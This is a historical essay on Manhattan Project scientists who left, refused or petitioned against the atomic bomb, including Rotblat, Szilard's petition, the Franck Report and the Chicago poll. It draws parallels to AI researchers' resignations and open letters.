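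Rotblat decided to leave because Chadwick told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb. In a 1989 interview, he was sure he had heard this in October 1944, before the Alsos Mission found its evidence in Strasbourg. He may have misremembered the date, since he also said in that interview that he had arrived at Los Alamos in January, while Groves's appointment book has him in Washington, on his way there, on 25 February. But Chadwick saw intelligence that the laboratory's scientists did not, so he could have known by October.

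When Chadwick passed on Rotblat's request to leave, the head of security at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a spy. According to the file, he planned to return to England, fly east and parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. The agents had based this claim on his visits to a young woman in Santa Fe. The Independent's *Sir Joseph Rotblat* (2005) identifies her as an Englishwoman in New Mexico for treatment for a hearing problem. Chadwick had approved the visits, though they broke a security rule. Rotblat could show that many of the dates and places the agents had recorded were impossible.

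The security chief admitted the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. According to The New York Review of Books, officials threatened to arrest him if he told anyone. He and Chadwick agreed to say he was worried about his wife, which was true. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Brown thinks there was more to Rotblat's departure. As Wellerstein summarises his argument, Groves was alarmed that French scientists on the British side of the project wanted to visit Frédéric Joliot-Curie, by then a known Communist, in newly liberated Paris. To calm the Americans, Chadwick had reason to remove everyone who was not British from his team, including Rotblat, who was still a Polish citizen. In this version, Chadwick partly pushed him out. The dispute surfaced only in December, so if Rotblat's October date is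 right, he had already decided to leave and the dispute can only have made leaving easier. Chadwick also wanted him back in Liverpool. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, quotes Chadwick on the "very obvious advantages" of his return, since nobody in England knew more about cyclotrons. Brown calls the departure far more complicated than Rotblat's account of it, "but no less noble".

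Rotblat did not publish that account for forty years. The threat of arrest explains his silence at Los Alamos, but he felt free to talk once he was back in England, and later said that he had not wanted to discuss it. He wrote the article because the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* asked him to, and because one of its editors, John Holdren, made it a condition of a favour. In it he warned readers that he had left out personal matters that might be important. Martin Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) describes further problems with the account. Rotblat wrote that a box containing all his documents had vanished from a train on the way home, yet his archive in Cambridge holds many of his papers from Los Alamos. None of this disproves his stated motive, but the evidence for it is mostly his own recollection, written down decades later.

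### What his departure changed

Rotblat's departure made no visible difference to the bomb. He had been measuring the gamma rays that accompany fission, and The Independent writes that he made no significant contribution at Los Alamos and sometimes complained of having nothing to do. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford were already running. His earlier work in Liverpool probably helped the bomb's development more than his leaving hindered it.

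He might have had some influence if he had been able to explain himself. The security officers may have feared this, or they may only have wanted to stop the news about Germany from spreading. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, writes in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Groves tried to limit that news so that the scientists would keep working.

Rotblat's decision to leave kept him out of the United States until 1964, according to Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Joseph Rotblat*. He continued in nuclear research at first. In Liverpool he rebuilt Chadwick's department, and for several years he taught physicists who he knew would join Britain's atomic programme. He moved to medical physics at a London hospital in 1950.

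### Pugwash

Rotblat's influence on nuclear policy came later. After the Castle Bravo test of 1954, a Japanese scientist gave him an analysis of the dust that had fallen on a fishing boat. He deduced that most of the bomb's energy had come from fission, so it had produced far more radioactive fallout than the public had been told, and he published this finding despite official opposition. In 1955 he signed a manifesto by Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell against nuclear war. Two years later, a Canadian millionaire paid for 22 people, nearly all of them scientists, to meet in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Pugwash conferences have continued since. Participants from both sides of the Cold War spoke in confidence and represented only themselves. Rotblat ran the organisation until 1973, and he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

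It is hard to tell how much Pugwash achieved. An essay by Underwood, which Johnston introduces in *Joseph Rotblat* (2008), credits Rotblat with "landmark achievements", including the 1963 test ban treaty and the 1972 treaties on biological weapons and missile defences. Calogero and Hinde, two of Rotblat's friends, say more modestly in their obituary, *Joseph Rotblat* (2006), that many people credit Pugwash with facilitating such agreements. The Independent points out that confidential discussions leave little trace, but gives one definite example, the first link between Henry Kissinger and the North Vietnamese, which Pugwash provided in 1967. *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012), a review of Brown's biography in Times Higher Education, says the organisation was sometimes poorly led. Governments negotiated the treaties and had their own reasons for signing them, so "facilitating" seems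 about the right word for Pugwash's role.

Rotblat could have done all of this even if he had stayed at Los Alamos. At Pugwash he met former colleagues who had stayed until the end, and most of the agreements credited to the conferences came before he told his story publicly. He was useful because he understood the weapons and kept at the work for decades.

### Was he the only one?

The museum that publishes the 1989 interview calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. The Independent says he was one of two who quit Los Alamos for such reasons, but doesn't name the other. Calogero and Hinde write that he was "perhaps the only" one. Their caution is justified, because Rotblat officially left because of his wife, and others may have hidden their reasons in the same way and never written about them. He is best described as the only scientist known to have left for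 moral reasons.

Two common mistakes make Rotblat's departure look more important or easier than it was. Mental Floss' *I Will Have Nothing to Do with a Bomb!* says that he came to Los Alamos to head the theoretical division, but that was Hans Bethe's job, and losing Bethe would have hurt the project. Physics World's *Joseph Rotblat dies* (2005) has him resigning after Germany had surrendered, when everyone knew that the German threat was over, but he left more than four months before the surrender.

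Several other physicists refused to take part. The most prominent was Meitner, who had fled Germany because of her Jewish ancestry. She and her nephew Otto Frisch had worked out that Hahn's results meant the uranium nucleus was splitting. *The Physicist Who Wanted No Part in a Bomb*, published by NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports that she turned down an invitation to join the project, saying "I will have nothing to do with a bomb." Peace Magazine's *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb* says that she never seems to have regretted it. It also praises Franco Rasetti, who had worked with Fermi in Rome. Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb* includes the German-born theorist Max Born among those who refused.

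Isidor Rabi often appears in such lists, but he is a less clear case. He declined to become Oppenheimer's deputy at Los Alamos but advised the laboratory as a consultant.

None of these refusals appears to have delayed the bomb. Frisch went to Los Alamos, and the project had many other able physicists. Refusing was simpler than leaving. Meitner could give her reason openly because she had never learned the project's secrets, and she did not have to abandon colleagues or unfinished work.

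### Why the others stayed

Rotblat asked other scientists why they kept working on the bomb, both before he decided to leave and long afterwards. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all of these scientists belonged to a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

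Rotblat is not a neutral witness, and his ranking is based on conversations rather than a survey. He also judges his colleagues as if they had known what he knew, but Chadwick had told him about Germany privately, and word from the Alsos Mission reached Los Alamos much later. Many of them had to face the question of whether to leave only when Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the Trinity test. By then they had spent two years on the problem and were close to solving it. Rotblat said of such work that "it becomes an addiction", a remark AI writers like to quote, and that people find the justification afterwards. Robert Wilson, who led the cyclotron group in which Rotblat worked, had qualms about the bomb and spoke about them later, but he too stayed until it was finished.

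There were also good reasons to stay. People were still dying in the Pacific war, and a scientist who believed the bomb would end it had a moral reason to finish the job. Anyone who thought the laboratory would succeed without them could expect to achieve nothing by leaving, and would lose any say in what happened next. The Chicago scientists who advised against a surprise attack on Japan in 1945 could do so because they still worked for the project. Rotblat had no part in that argument, and was in Liverpool when he heard the news of Hiroshima.

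But people had to use that influence in time. Some of the scientists Rotblat spoke to meant to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test, which left them three weeks before Hiroshima. Others planned to wait until peace came, when they could still affect what happened to nuclear weapons but not the decision to use the first ones.

### Models for AI researchers

The mathematician Y Cooper argues in the Scientific American essay *This Year’s Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI* that AI researchers should take Rotblat and Meitner as role models instead of Oppenheimer. Cooper wrote it after researchers won 2024 Nobel Prizes for work related to AI and a group of Japanese atomic bomb survivors won the peace prize. The essay compares Rotblat with Ed Newton-Rex, who resigned from Stability AI because the company trained its models on copyrighted work without paying, and with Suchir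 Balaji, who left OpenAI over similar concerns. It compares Meitner with Meredith Whittaker, who in 2018 spoke for Google employees opposed to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI to help with drone targeting.

Whittaker is an odd match for Meitner, who refused alone and from outside, because Whittaker worked at Google and was part of a group. Hers is also the only one of these modern cases in which Cooper reports that the employer gave in, with Google dropping Maven under pressure from its workers. So the essay's best evidence that dissent can work comes from people who stayed and protested together.

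Nielsen (2023), in *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, a talk to an audience that included many AI workers, recommends Rotblat's memoir but wants people to understand the participants' choices before judging them. He describes meeting a senior employee of an AI company who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 per cent, and who explained that in the meantime the job paid for a nice house and car. Some of Rotblat's colleagues had also worried about their careers. *Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a different lesson from Rotblat, that a social group strongly shapes what its members think. Its writer had recently moved to Oxford and noticed this happening there.

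### The resignations of 2026

Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left Google DeepMind after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises his July post explaining why. Turner objected that the contract did not restrict killer robots or mass surveillance. He had spent months trying to prevent such a deal from inside the company. He persuaded Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, and he sent Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, a 25-page proposal with contract terms and methods of oversight. By his account, the proposal went to policy staff, who did not address it before Google signed. About 600 employees reportedly also opposed the deal.

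Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from DeepMind in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she joined in 2023 and first worked on AI for electricity grids. The day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and said she no longer expected the technology to do more good than harm. Of these cases, hers is the closest to Rotblat's, because she too had joined for one purpose and found her employer serving another.

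Jacob Coxon objected to the race itself. He resigned from Anthropic in September, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

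All three could give their reasons at once, to colleagues and to the public, whereas Rotblat had to let his friends think he was going home to look for his wife. A resignation today can therefore persuade other people, as his could not. So far, though, the documented results have been publicity. Google had signed its contract before Turner and Liguori left, and neither resignation undid it.

They may still have been right to leave. Rotblat had agreed to work on a bomb only to deter Hitler, and when that reason disappeared he no longer thought his part in it was justified. That argument holds even if his leaving had no effect on the project. Someone who stays to change a decision is instead making a claim about results, and has to ask whether there is still time to change it. Turner had asked himself that, and left when the contract was signed. Rotblat, asked in effect whether he would join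 such a project again if a similar threat arose, wrote in 1985, "I am not sure even about myself."

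## What the scientists advised before Hiroshima

Most of the scientists who had joined the project out of fear of Germany stayed after Germany's defeat, and some of them tried to influence what the government did with the bomb. Between March and July 1945, scientists at the Met Lab in Chicago wrote a memorandum, a report and a petition, and voted in a poll. They disagreed with one another, most of those who voted accepted some military use, and President Truman probably never saw their papers. Even so, later writers often merge the papers and the poll into one plea against the bomb, which they say Truman read and rejected.

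### Szilard's visit to Byrnes

With Germany nearly beaten, Szilard began to ask what the bomb was for. In March 1945 he wrote a memorandum to Roosevelt, warning of an atomic arms race with the Soviet Union, suggesting that the bomb's use be delayed, and proposing a cabinet-level committee to hear scientists' views. Eleanor Roosevelt agreed to a meeting on 8 May. As Szilard told it, he expected Compton to scold him for going outside the chain of command, but Compton read the memorandum carefully and said he hoped the President would read it. A few minutes later Szilard heard that Roosevelt had died.

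Szilard knew nobody who could reach Truman, so he looked for a colleague with connections in Kansas City, Truman's political base, and soon had an appointment at the White House. Truman's appointments secretary read the memorandum and sent him to see James Byrnes in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Byrnes held no office at the time, and Szilard did not know that Byrnes would soon be secretary of state. Szilard went in late May with the chemist Harold Urey and Walter Bartky, the associate director of the Met Lab.

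Szilard argued that the government should not reveal the bomb, even by testing it, until it had decided how to handle the postwar situation. Byrnes replied that the bomb had cost two billion dollars and Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. He also thought American military power would make the Soviet Union easier to manage in eastern Europe. Russia, he said, had no uranium, according to Groves. Szilard shared Byrnes's worry about Soviet behaviour but was "completely flabbergasted" by the idea that rattling the bomb would improve it. He feared an arms race that might destroy both countries.

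This is Szilard's version, recorded many years later. He concedes in it that Byrnes was partly right about secrecy, because governments form policies only under pressure and a secret bomb would have put no pressure on them.

The Army was furious about the trip. Groves told Bartky that Szilard had gravely breached security by giving a secret paper to Byrnes, who Groves said did not know how to handle one. Yet Byrnes was Truman's personal representative on the Interim Committee, which was about to advise on the bomb's use.

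### What the Interim Committee recommended

Stimson had set up the committee in May with Truman's approval. Its official task began with wartime controls and later publicity, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014). Besides Stimson and Byrnes, the members were Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton (Arthur's brother and the president of MIT), Ralph Bard of the Navy Department and William Clayton of the State Department. Arthur Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer made up its Scientific Panel and attended the meeting of 31 May.

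Stimson opened this meeting by calling the project "a new relationship of man to the universe" and a possible menace to civilisation, according to the minutes quoted in *Announcing DOOMSDAY MACHINES* (Wellerstein 2024). Scientists who worried about the bomb's long-term consequences therefore had a sympathetic listener in the chairman, though he still expected to use it. In Christopher Nolan's film, by contrast, Oppenheimer struggles at the meeting to make Stimson take the bomb seriously.

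The next day, only a few days after Szilard's visit to Spartanburg, Byrnes recommended that the United States use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, and the committee agreed. It left the final choice of target to the military, according to the meeting notes quoted in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002). The committee had allowed the Scientific Panel to tell colleagues that the committee existed, and Compton did so when he returned to Chicago. He seems not to have told them what it was recommending, so the Met Lab scientists set out to influence a decision they thought was still open.

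### The Franck Report

Compton tried to calm the uproar over Szilard's trip by appointing a committee to consider whether and how to use the bomb. Its chairman was James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany after Hitler came to power, and Szilard was one of its seven members. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), completed on 11 June, made a strategic case, mostly about the years after the war.

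They first considered how the United States might stay safe without an international agreement. It could not keep the science secret for more than a few years, because foreign physicists already knew the basic facts. It could not control all the uranium, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and almost certainly had some. A larger stockpile would not help much, because an enemy who feared having fewer weapons would be tempted to strike first, and American industry was concentrated in a few cities. The remaining options were to spread the population and industry across the country or to negotiate an international agreement.

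An agreement would require trust, and Franck and his colleagues thought other countries would not trust a nation that had secretly built such a weapon and then used it without warning. They proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, so that America could say, "You see what weapon we had but did not use."

Retellings usually leave out what the scientists wrote next. After a demonstration, the United States could use the bomb against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or evacuate an area. If an international agreement looked unlikely, they thought even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the arms race sooner, and the United States would do better to keep quiet and extend its lead. They expected other nations to need three or four years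 to overcome that lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

They also answered Byrnes's argument to Szilard about Congress and the money. The United States had large stocks of poison gas, and polls showed that the public opposed using it even to shorten the war. The scientists thought Americans could accept that a country sometimes prepares a weapon only for an extreme emergency.

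Franck took the report to Washington. According to the Nuclear Museum, one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so Franck left it with an assistant. Compton attached a note objecting that Franck's committee had not considered how many lives the bomb might save, or that, unless it was used, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. The first objection was wrong, because the committee had written that a loss of international confidence might outweigh "the saving of American lives". Byers suspects that Compton meant to weaken the report's effect. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report.

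### The Scientific Panel's answer

In his note, Compton assured Stimson that the Scientific Panel would consider the report. The panel replied on 16 June with *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). Its members reported that their colleagues' opinions were "not unanimous", ranging from support for a purely technical demonstration to support for whatever military use would best induce surrender. They were closer to the second view. They could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and wrote that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

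They did not describe any demonstrations they had considered or explain why each would fail. They also claimed no special competence in the political, social and military problems that the bomb raised. Whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender was one of those problems, yet officials could now quote four of the country's leading physicists on it.

The panel also advised, in a passage people rarely quote, that before using the bomb the United States should tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about its progress and invite suggestions for cooperation. This resembled what Bohr had urged on Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944. According to Atomic Archive, the Interim Committee considered the panel's views on 21 June. It again supported using the bomb without warning, against a war plant surrounded by other buildings. It concluded only that Truman should mention a new weapon to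 the allies when he met them in July. The committee followed this advice less closely than the panel's advice on using the bomb, which agreed with what the committee had already recommended.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (2020) is right about Franck and his committee. But Fermi, Lawrence, Compton and Oppenheimer, who were at least as prominent, recommended military use.

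### The poll

In July, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Met Lab, to find out what its scientists thought. Daniels took the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to members of their groups (Daniels 1945, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*). Each voter chose one option and put its number in an envelope. Daniels gives the date as Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday, so the date is uncertain.

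| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
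| Make a public experimental demonstration but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels did not poll the Argonne Laboratory or the Patent Division. He reported that about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he did poll had voted, which implies a staff of about 225 in those sections. Gizmodo (2010) gives a figure of about 250.

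People have since added up these votes in at least four ways. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who administered the project under Groves, combined the first two options and wrote that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb in a military setting. In 1960, *U.S. News & World Report* combined the second and third and found 72 per cent for a demonstration. *The First Nuclear Protest* (Mitchell, 2021) also counts the fourth option and reports over 80 per cent for a demonstration. Anyone who combines the first three can say that 87 per cent accepted military use if Japan did not surrender.

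All four sums are correct, but nearly half the voters chose "a military demonstration in Japan", which Daniels did not define. It could have meant an explosion over an empty area or an attack on a military target. Compton had told Stimson in June that there was no acceptable alternative to direct military use. In July he wrote that this option matched "my own preference", which is consistent with his June advice only if he understood the option as an attack. The clearest result is that only 19 of the 150 voters, or 13 per cent, chose either of the last two options, which ruled out military use in the war.

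### Two versions of Szilard's petition

By early July, Szilard no longer expected to persuade the government. The Franck Report had argued from expediency, but he now wanted scientists to oppose the bombing of cities on moral grounds. In *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945), which he sent with the first draft of his petition, he admitted that the chance of influencing events might be small. He reminded his colleagues that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes. Those Germans could have lost their liberty or their lives by protesting, whereas the scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors.

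The 3 July draft of Szilard's petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), differs a good deal from the final text of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945).

| | Draft of 3 July | Final text of 17 July |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the President | Rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war" | Rule them out unless the Allies' terms are public in detail and Japan, knowing them, has refused to surrender |
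| If Japan refuses | America might need to re-examine its position | America might be forced to use the bomb; the President should first weigh the moral responsibilities |
| Japanese cities | Atomic bombs are mainly a means for the "ruthless annihilation of cities" | No direct mention |
| American air raids on Japan | The same methods that Americans condemned when Germany bombed England | No mention |
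| Signatures at the Met Lab | 59 | 70 |

Szilard softened the petition because some colleagues said they would sign a milder one. He had noticed that almost no chemists had signed the first version. The chemists he asked thought the only question was whether using the bomb would save more lives than continuing the war without it. The new wording seems to have persuaded some of them, as about 20 of the 70 final signers worked in chemistry.

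Neither version asked the government never to use the bomb. The argument in July's first draft already allowed for a change of position if Japan rejected public terms, and the final text made this an explicit condition. Mitchell quotes the draft's stronger request as if it were the petition, though Szilard never submitted that draft. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) goes further, describing his original position as a plea to avoid using the bomb at all costs.

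One could argue that the government met the petition's first condition. On 26 July the Allies published the Potsdam Declaration, which gave terms for Japan, and Japan did not accept them. But the declaration did not mention the atomic bomb and left the Emperor's future unclear, so the signers might well have replied that the terms were not set out "in detail". Their second request, that Truman then weigh the moral question himself, would still have applied.

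Szilard's final text also does not request a demonstration. The museum's *To Demonstrate, or not to Demonstrate?* refers to "the scientists' petition promoting a demonstration", but that phrase better describes a separate petition from Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Howard Gest, who signed the Oak Ridge petition as a young chemist, later found it in the National Archives, and he counts 67 signatures on it in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. The signers wanted the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb, and give Japan time to consider surrender, before using it "without restriction".

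The physicist Eugene Wigner had brought Szilard's petition to Oak Ridge, where the Army stopped it from circulating further. It did not circulate at Los Alamos. Edward Teller received a copy there and consulted Oppenheimer, who persuaded him that scientists should not apply that kind of political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of having agreed, though the historian Martin Sherwin, whom Gest cites, suspects that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer all along.

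### How many people signed

The 70 signatures were a substantial share of the Met Lab's scientists. If Daniels was polling a group of 225 to 250, 70 people would be about 30 per cent of it. The comparison is rough because the signers included technicians and research assistants, and at least one physicist from Argonne. Some senior people did not sign. Of the seven people who wrote the Franck Report, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson are on the final list.

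The whole project's workforce had peaked at about 125,000, so there was one signature from Chicago for roughly every 1,800 workers. Including the Oak Ridge petition and a third one dated 13 July, Gest counts about 152 signers, or roughly one for every 800 workers. But these figures are weak evidence of what the other workers thought, because many did not know that they were making a bomb, and the Army kept people at Oak Ridge from seeing the petition even when they did know.

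### From Compton to a file

Szilard wanted to send the petition directly to the White House. Several colleagues, above all Franck, would support it only if it went through official channels. Szilard gave in and regretted it later, because he suspected that those channels would hold the petition until the war was over. (Franck's name is not among the 70.)

On 19 July Szilard gave the petition to Compton and asked that only the person authorised to open the President's mail open the envelope. Compton sent it to Nichols on 24 July, along with the poll and the other petitions, and urged speed. The next day Nichols forwarded the papers to Groves and recommended that they go to the President "with the proper comments". He thought this would help keep scientists with political ideas within proper channels. He also assured Groves that the papers, taken together, generally supported the existing plans.

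Groves kept the papers for a week. On 1 August a messenger took them to Stimson's office, where Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, put them in a secret file. According to the museum's account of Szilard's campaign, Stimson was still in Europe, but Gest points out that he had returned on 30 July. Truman, however, was away until after Hiroshima.

In May 1946 the committee's secretary, Gordon Arneson, wrote a memorandum explaining why the papers had gone no further. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question of using the bomb, that scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and that the President had been out of the country. He described the petition as urging that the bomb "not be used in the present war", without mentioning the condition. Gest calls this a blatant distortion. *False Dissenters* (American Diplomacy, 2001) says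 Compton had already made a similar mistake in his summaries, and traces to him the myth that the Chicago scientists opposed any atomic attack on Japan. Officials who disagreed with the signers were thus the first to describe them as absolute opponents of the bomb, and the signers' later admirers repeated that description.

Gest found the envelope in the archives decades later. Someone had torn it open roughly, and it had no official receipt marks.

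Even careful writing on AI can get the petition's route wrong. Ord corrects several myths about the project elsewhere in his report, but he writes that the petition went to Truman through Byrnes. Szilard gave Byrnes a memorandum in May. The petition did not exist until July, and it went to Compton, Nichols, Groves and Harrison. Ord's mistake suggests that a future secretary of state considered the scientists' collective appeal and rejected it. In fact, Byrnes heard three scientists in his living room, and a few officials who regarded the matter as closed filed the petition away.

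After Hiroshima, Szilard declassified the petition with the local Army officer's permission and told the White House that he planned to publish it. Groves had it reclassified. An intelligence officer wrote to Szilard that readers might conclude that dissension in the project could have slowed its work. The petition stayed secret until the late 1950s.

### Groves and the signers

On 4 July, the date on Szilard's letter to his colleagues, Groves wrote to Frederick Lindemann (Lord Cherwell), Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask what he and Szilard had discussed in Washington in May 1943. Groves remarked that Szilard had not cooperated wholeheartedly on security. If Szilard had revealed secrets, Groves could have tried to prosecute him under the Espionage Act. The exchange appears in Groves and Lindemann (1945), *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*.

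Lindemann's answer did not help Groves. He wrote that Szilard had mostly talked about preventing an arms race, and had refused to discuss a technical point because he now worked for the American government. Lindemann thought Szilard's security was "good to the point of brusqueness". The museum places this search after Hiroshima, but the letters show that it began a month earlier, while Szilard was still collecting signatures. The petition may not have been the reason for Groves's letter, since he did not mention it and had been angry with Szilard since at least the trip to see Byrnes.

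The evidence that the Army punished the other signers is weaker. The National Archives hold two lists of them, probably from late 1945 and late 1946, which divide them into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with the signers' job titles, thinks it reasonable to conclude that the Army used the lists for retaliation. The lists do show that somebody was keeping track of the signers. But thousands of people left the project after the war, and a leaving date does not show that anyone was dismissed. Gest left Oak Ridge to return to graduate school, with a certificate from Stimson thanking him for effective service.

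The museum makes a more limited claim, that few signers were able to continue in weapons work because many could not get security clearance and others did not want to make weapons. Only being denied clearance would be a penalty, and the museum doesn't say how many signers were in each group. Szilard remained chief physicist of the Met Lab until 1946. A retelling in which the Army dismissed many people for signing goes beyond this evidence.

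### What Truman knew and decided

In the usual story, Truman weighed an invasion of Japan against the bomb and chose the bomb. Byers, citing Rhodes, writes that historians believe he made the decision on 1 June, after Byrnes reported the Interim Committee's view. Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, writes instead that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb.

Wellerstein argues that by the time Truman took office, the project no longer needed a president to keep it going. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross, 2026) summarises his argument that officials held no substantive debate about whether to use the bomb, and that Truman's main contribution was to leave their plans alone. Groves similarly described Truman's role as "one of noninterference".

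The military wanted to bomb Kyoto, Japan's former capital, but Stimson asked Truman to help him keep it off the target list, and Truman agreed. In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Wellerstein says he thinks Truman misunderstood this as a choice between a city and a military base, and so believed that Hiroshima was a base. Truman learned otherwise on 8 August, when the attack on Nagasaki was already under way. On 10 August he ordered the bombing to stop and told his cabinet that he was horrified at killing "all those kids".

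Much of the argument in *The Most Awful Responsibility* depends on what the documents leave out. Publishers Weekly's review of the book notes that Stimson's records of his briefings never mention telling Truman that civilians would die, and calls the argument "a remarkable act of reading between the lines". There is also some direct evidence. Officials gave Truman a sample announcement that named the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base", and he wrote in his journal that the bomb would be aimed at military personnel.

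Other evidence suggests that Truman was better informed. Stimson wrote in his diary, which Wellerstein reproduces in *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Documents*, that he showed Truman a telegram with the dates of the atomic operations and that Truman said it was just what he wanted. Ralph Bard, who objected to using the bomb without warning, left his post at the Navy Department on 1 July and, according to an account that Gest quotes, told Truman in person that an invasion would not be necessary. Truman's adviser Clark Clifford recalled in 1991 that Truman had told him he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. This is weak evidence of what Truman thought in July 1945, because Clifford was recalling, decades later, a conversation that took place after the war.

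The claim that he mistook Hiroshima for a base is therefore plausible but unproven. There is much stronger evidence that nobody asked him to choose whether to use the bomb. In *The Burden of the Bomb*, Lauder borrows a political scientist's phrase for this kind of assent, deciding "without actually choosing".

The petition would probably have changed nothing, even if Groves had sent it on at once. The officials who understood the plans had supported them for months. In March, when the undersecretary of war asked whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb, Groves answered that backing out would make a "complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work. Gest, who signed the petition hoping to influence the choice of targets, also came to think that the project had too much momentum to stop.

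Wellerstein's account leaves one way a petition might have mattered. If Truman stopped the bombing partly because he learned it was killing civilians in cities, a plain warning of this in July might have affected him sooner. Szilard's first draft gave such a warning when it referred to the annihilation of cities. His later changes brought in more signatures, but the final text mentioned only "attacks on Japan" and a general danger to cities after the war.

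This is speculation, but it is more useful than imagining, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists did on the 75th anniversary, a world in which Truman had "heeded" the Franck Report. There is no evidence that he received it. Wellerstein told the American Institute of Physics that historians of science have a bias towards putting scientists at the centre of their stories. Here, that bias makes it seem that Truman rejected the report, when it failed to reach him.

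### Open letters about AI

AI researchers have also signed appeals to the people in charge of a dangerous technology, but in public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, and newspapers around the world covered it. The heads of the labs knew about the letter, but the labs did not pause.

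No leader read Szilard's petition, so it is not evidence of how leaders respond to appeals from scientists. People who cite it as proof that petitions fail are right that it failed, but they mistake the cause. The 2023 letter is better evidence for their view, because its readers understood the request and still did not act on it. But a researcher thinking of signing an open letter today has no reason to be discouraged by what happened in 1945, because Szilard could not publish, could not recruit anyone outside the project, and had to rely on Groves to deliver a complaint about Groves's own programme.

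Dissent inside an AI company is the closer comparison. Like Szilard, Alex Turner made his case to Google through the proper channels while others finalized the decision, but Turner could then resign and publish his reasons. A company's managers can ignore an internal memo, but they have less power than Groves had to keep its existence secret.

Public appeals share one of Szilard's difficulties, which is that milder wording attracts more signatures. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. The statement did not ask them to stop or change anything they were doing, whereas Szilard's petition, even in its final form, asked the President not to use the bomb until he had met a condition.

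## Bohr's proposal and the failure of international control

Niels Bohr warned Churchill in person of an arms race in May 1944, and Roosevelt that August, a year before James Franck and his colleagues gave the same warning. He urged both leaders to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it, so that the governments could negotiate its control. They refused. After the war the American government made international control its official policy, but that effort had also failed by the end of 1946. Some writers on AI argue that international control came close to succeeding and that better advocacy could have achieved it, while others take the failures as proof that no government will give up a decisive technology.

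### What Bohr asked for

Bohr set out his ideas most fully in a memorandum for Roosevelt dated July 1944. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) summarizes it. Bohr predicted an arms race and thought only international control could prevent it. Control would require a complete exchange of information, some "guarantee of common security" and cooperation between scientists of different countries. He did not explain how any of this would work, including who would inspect, in what order countries would give things up, and what would become of the existing plants, bombs and ore.

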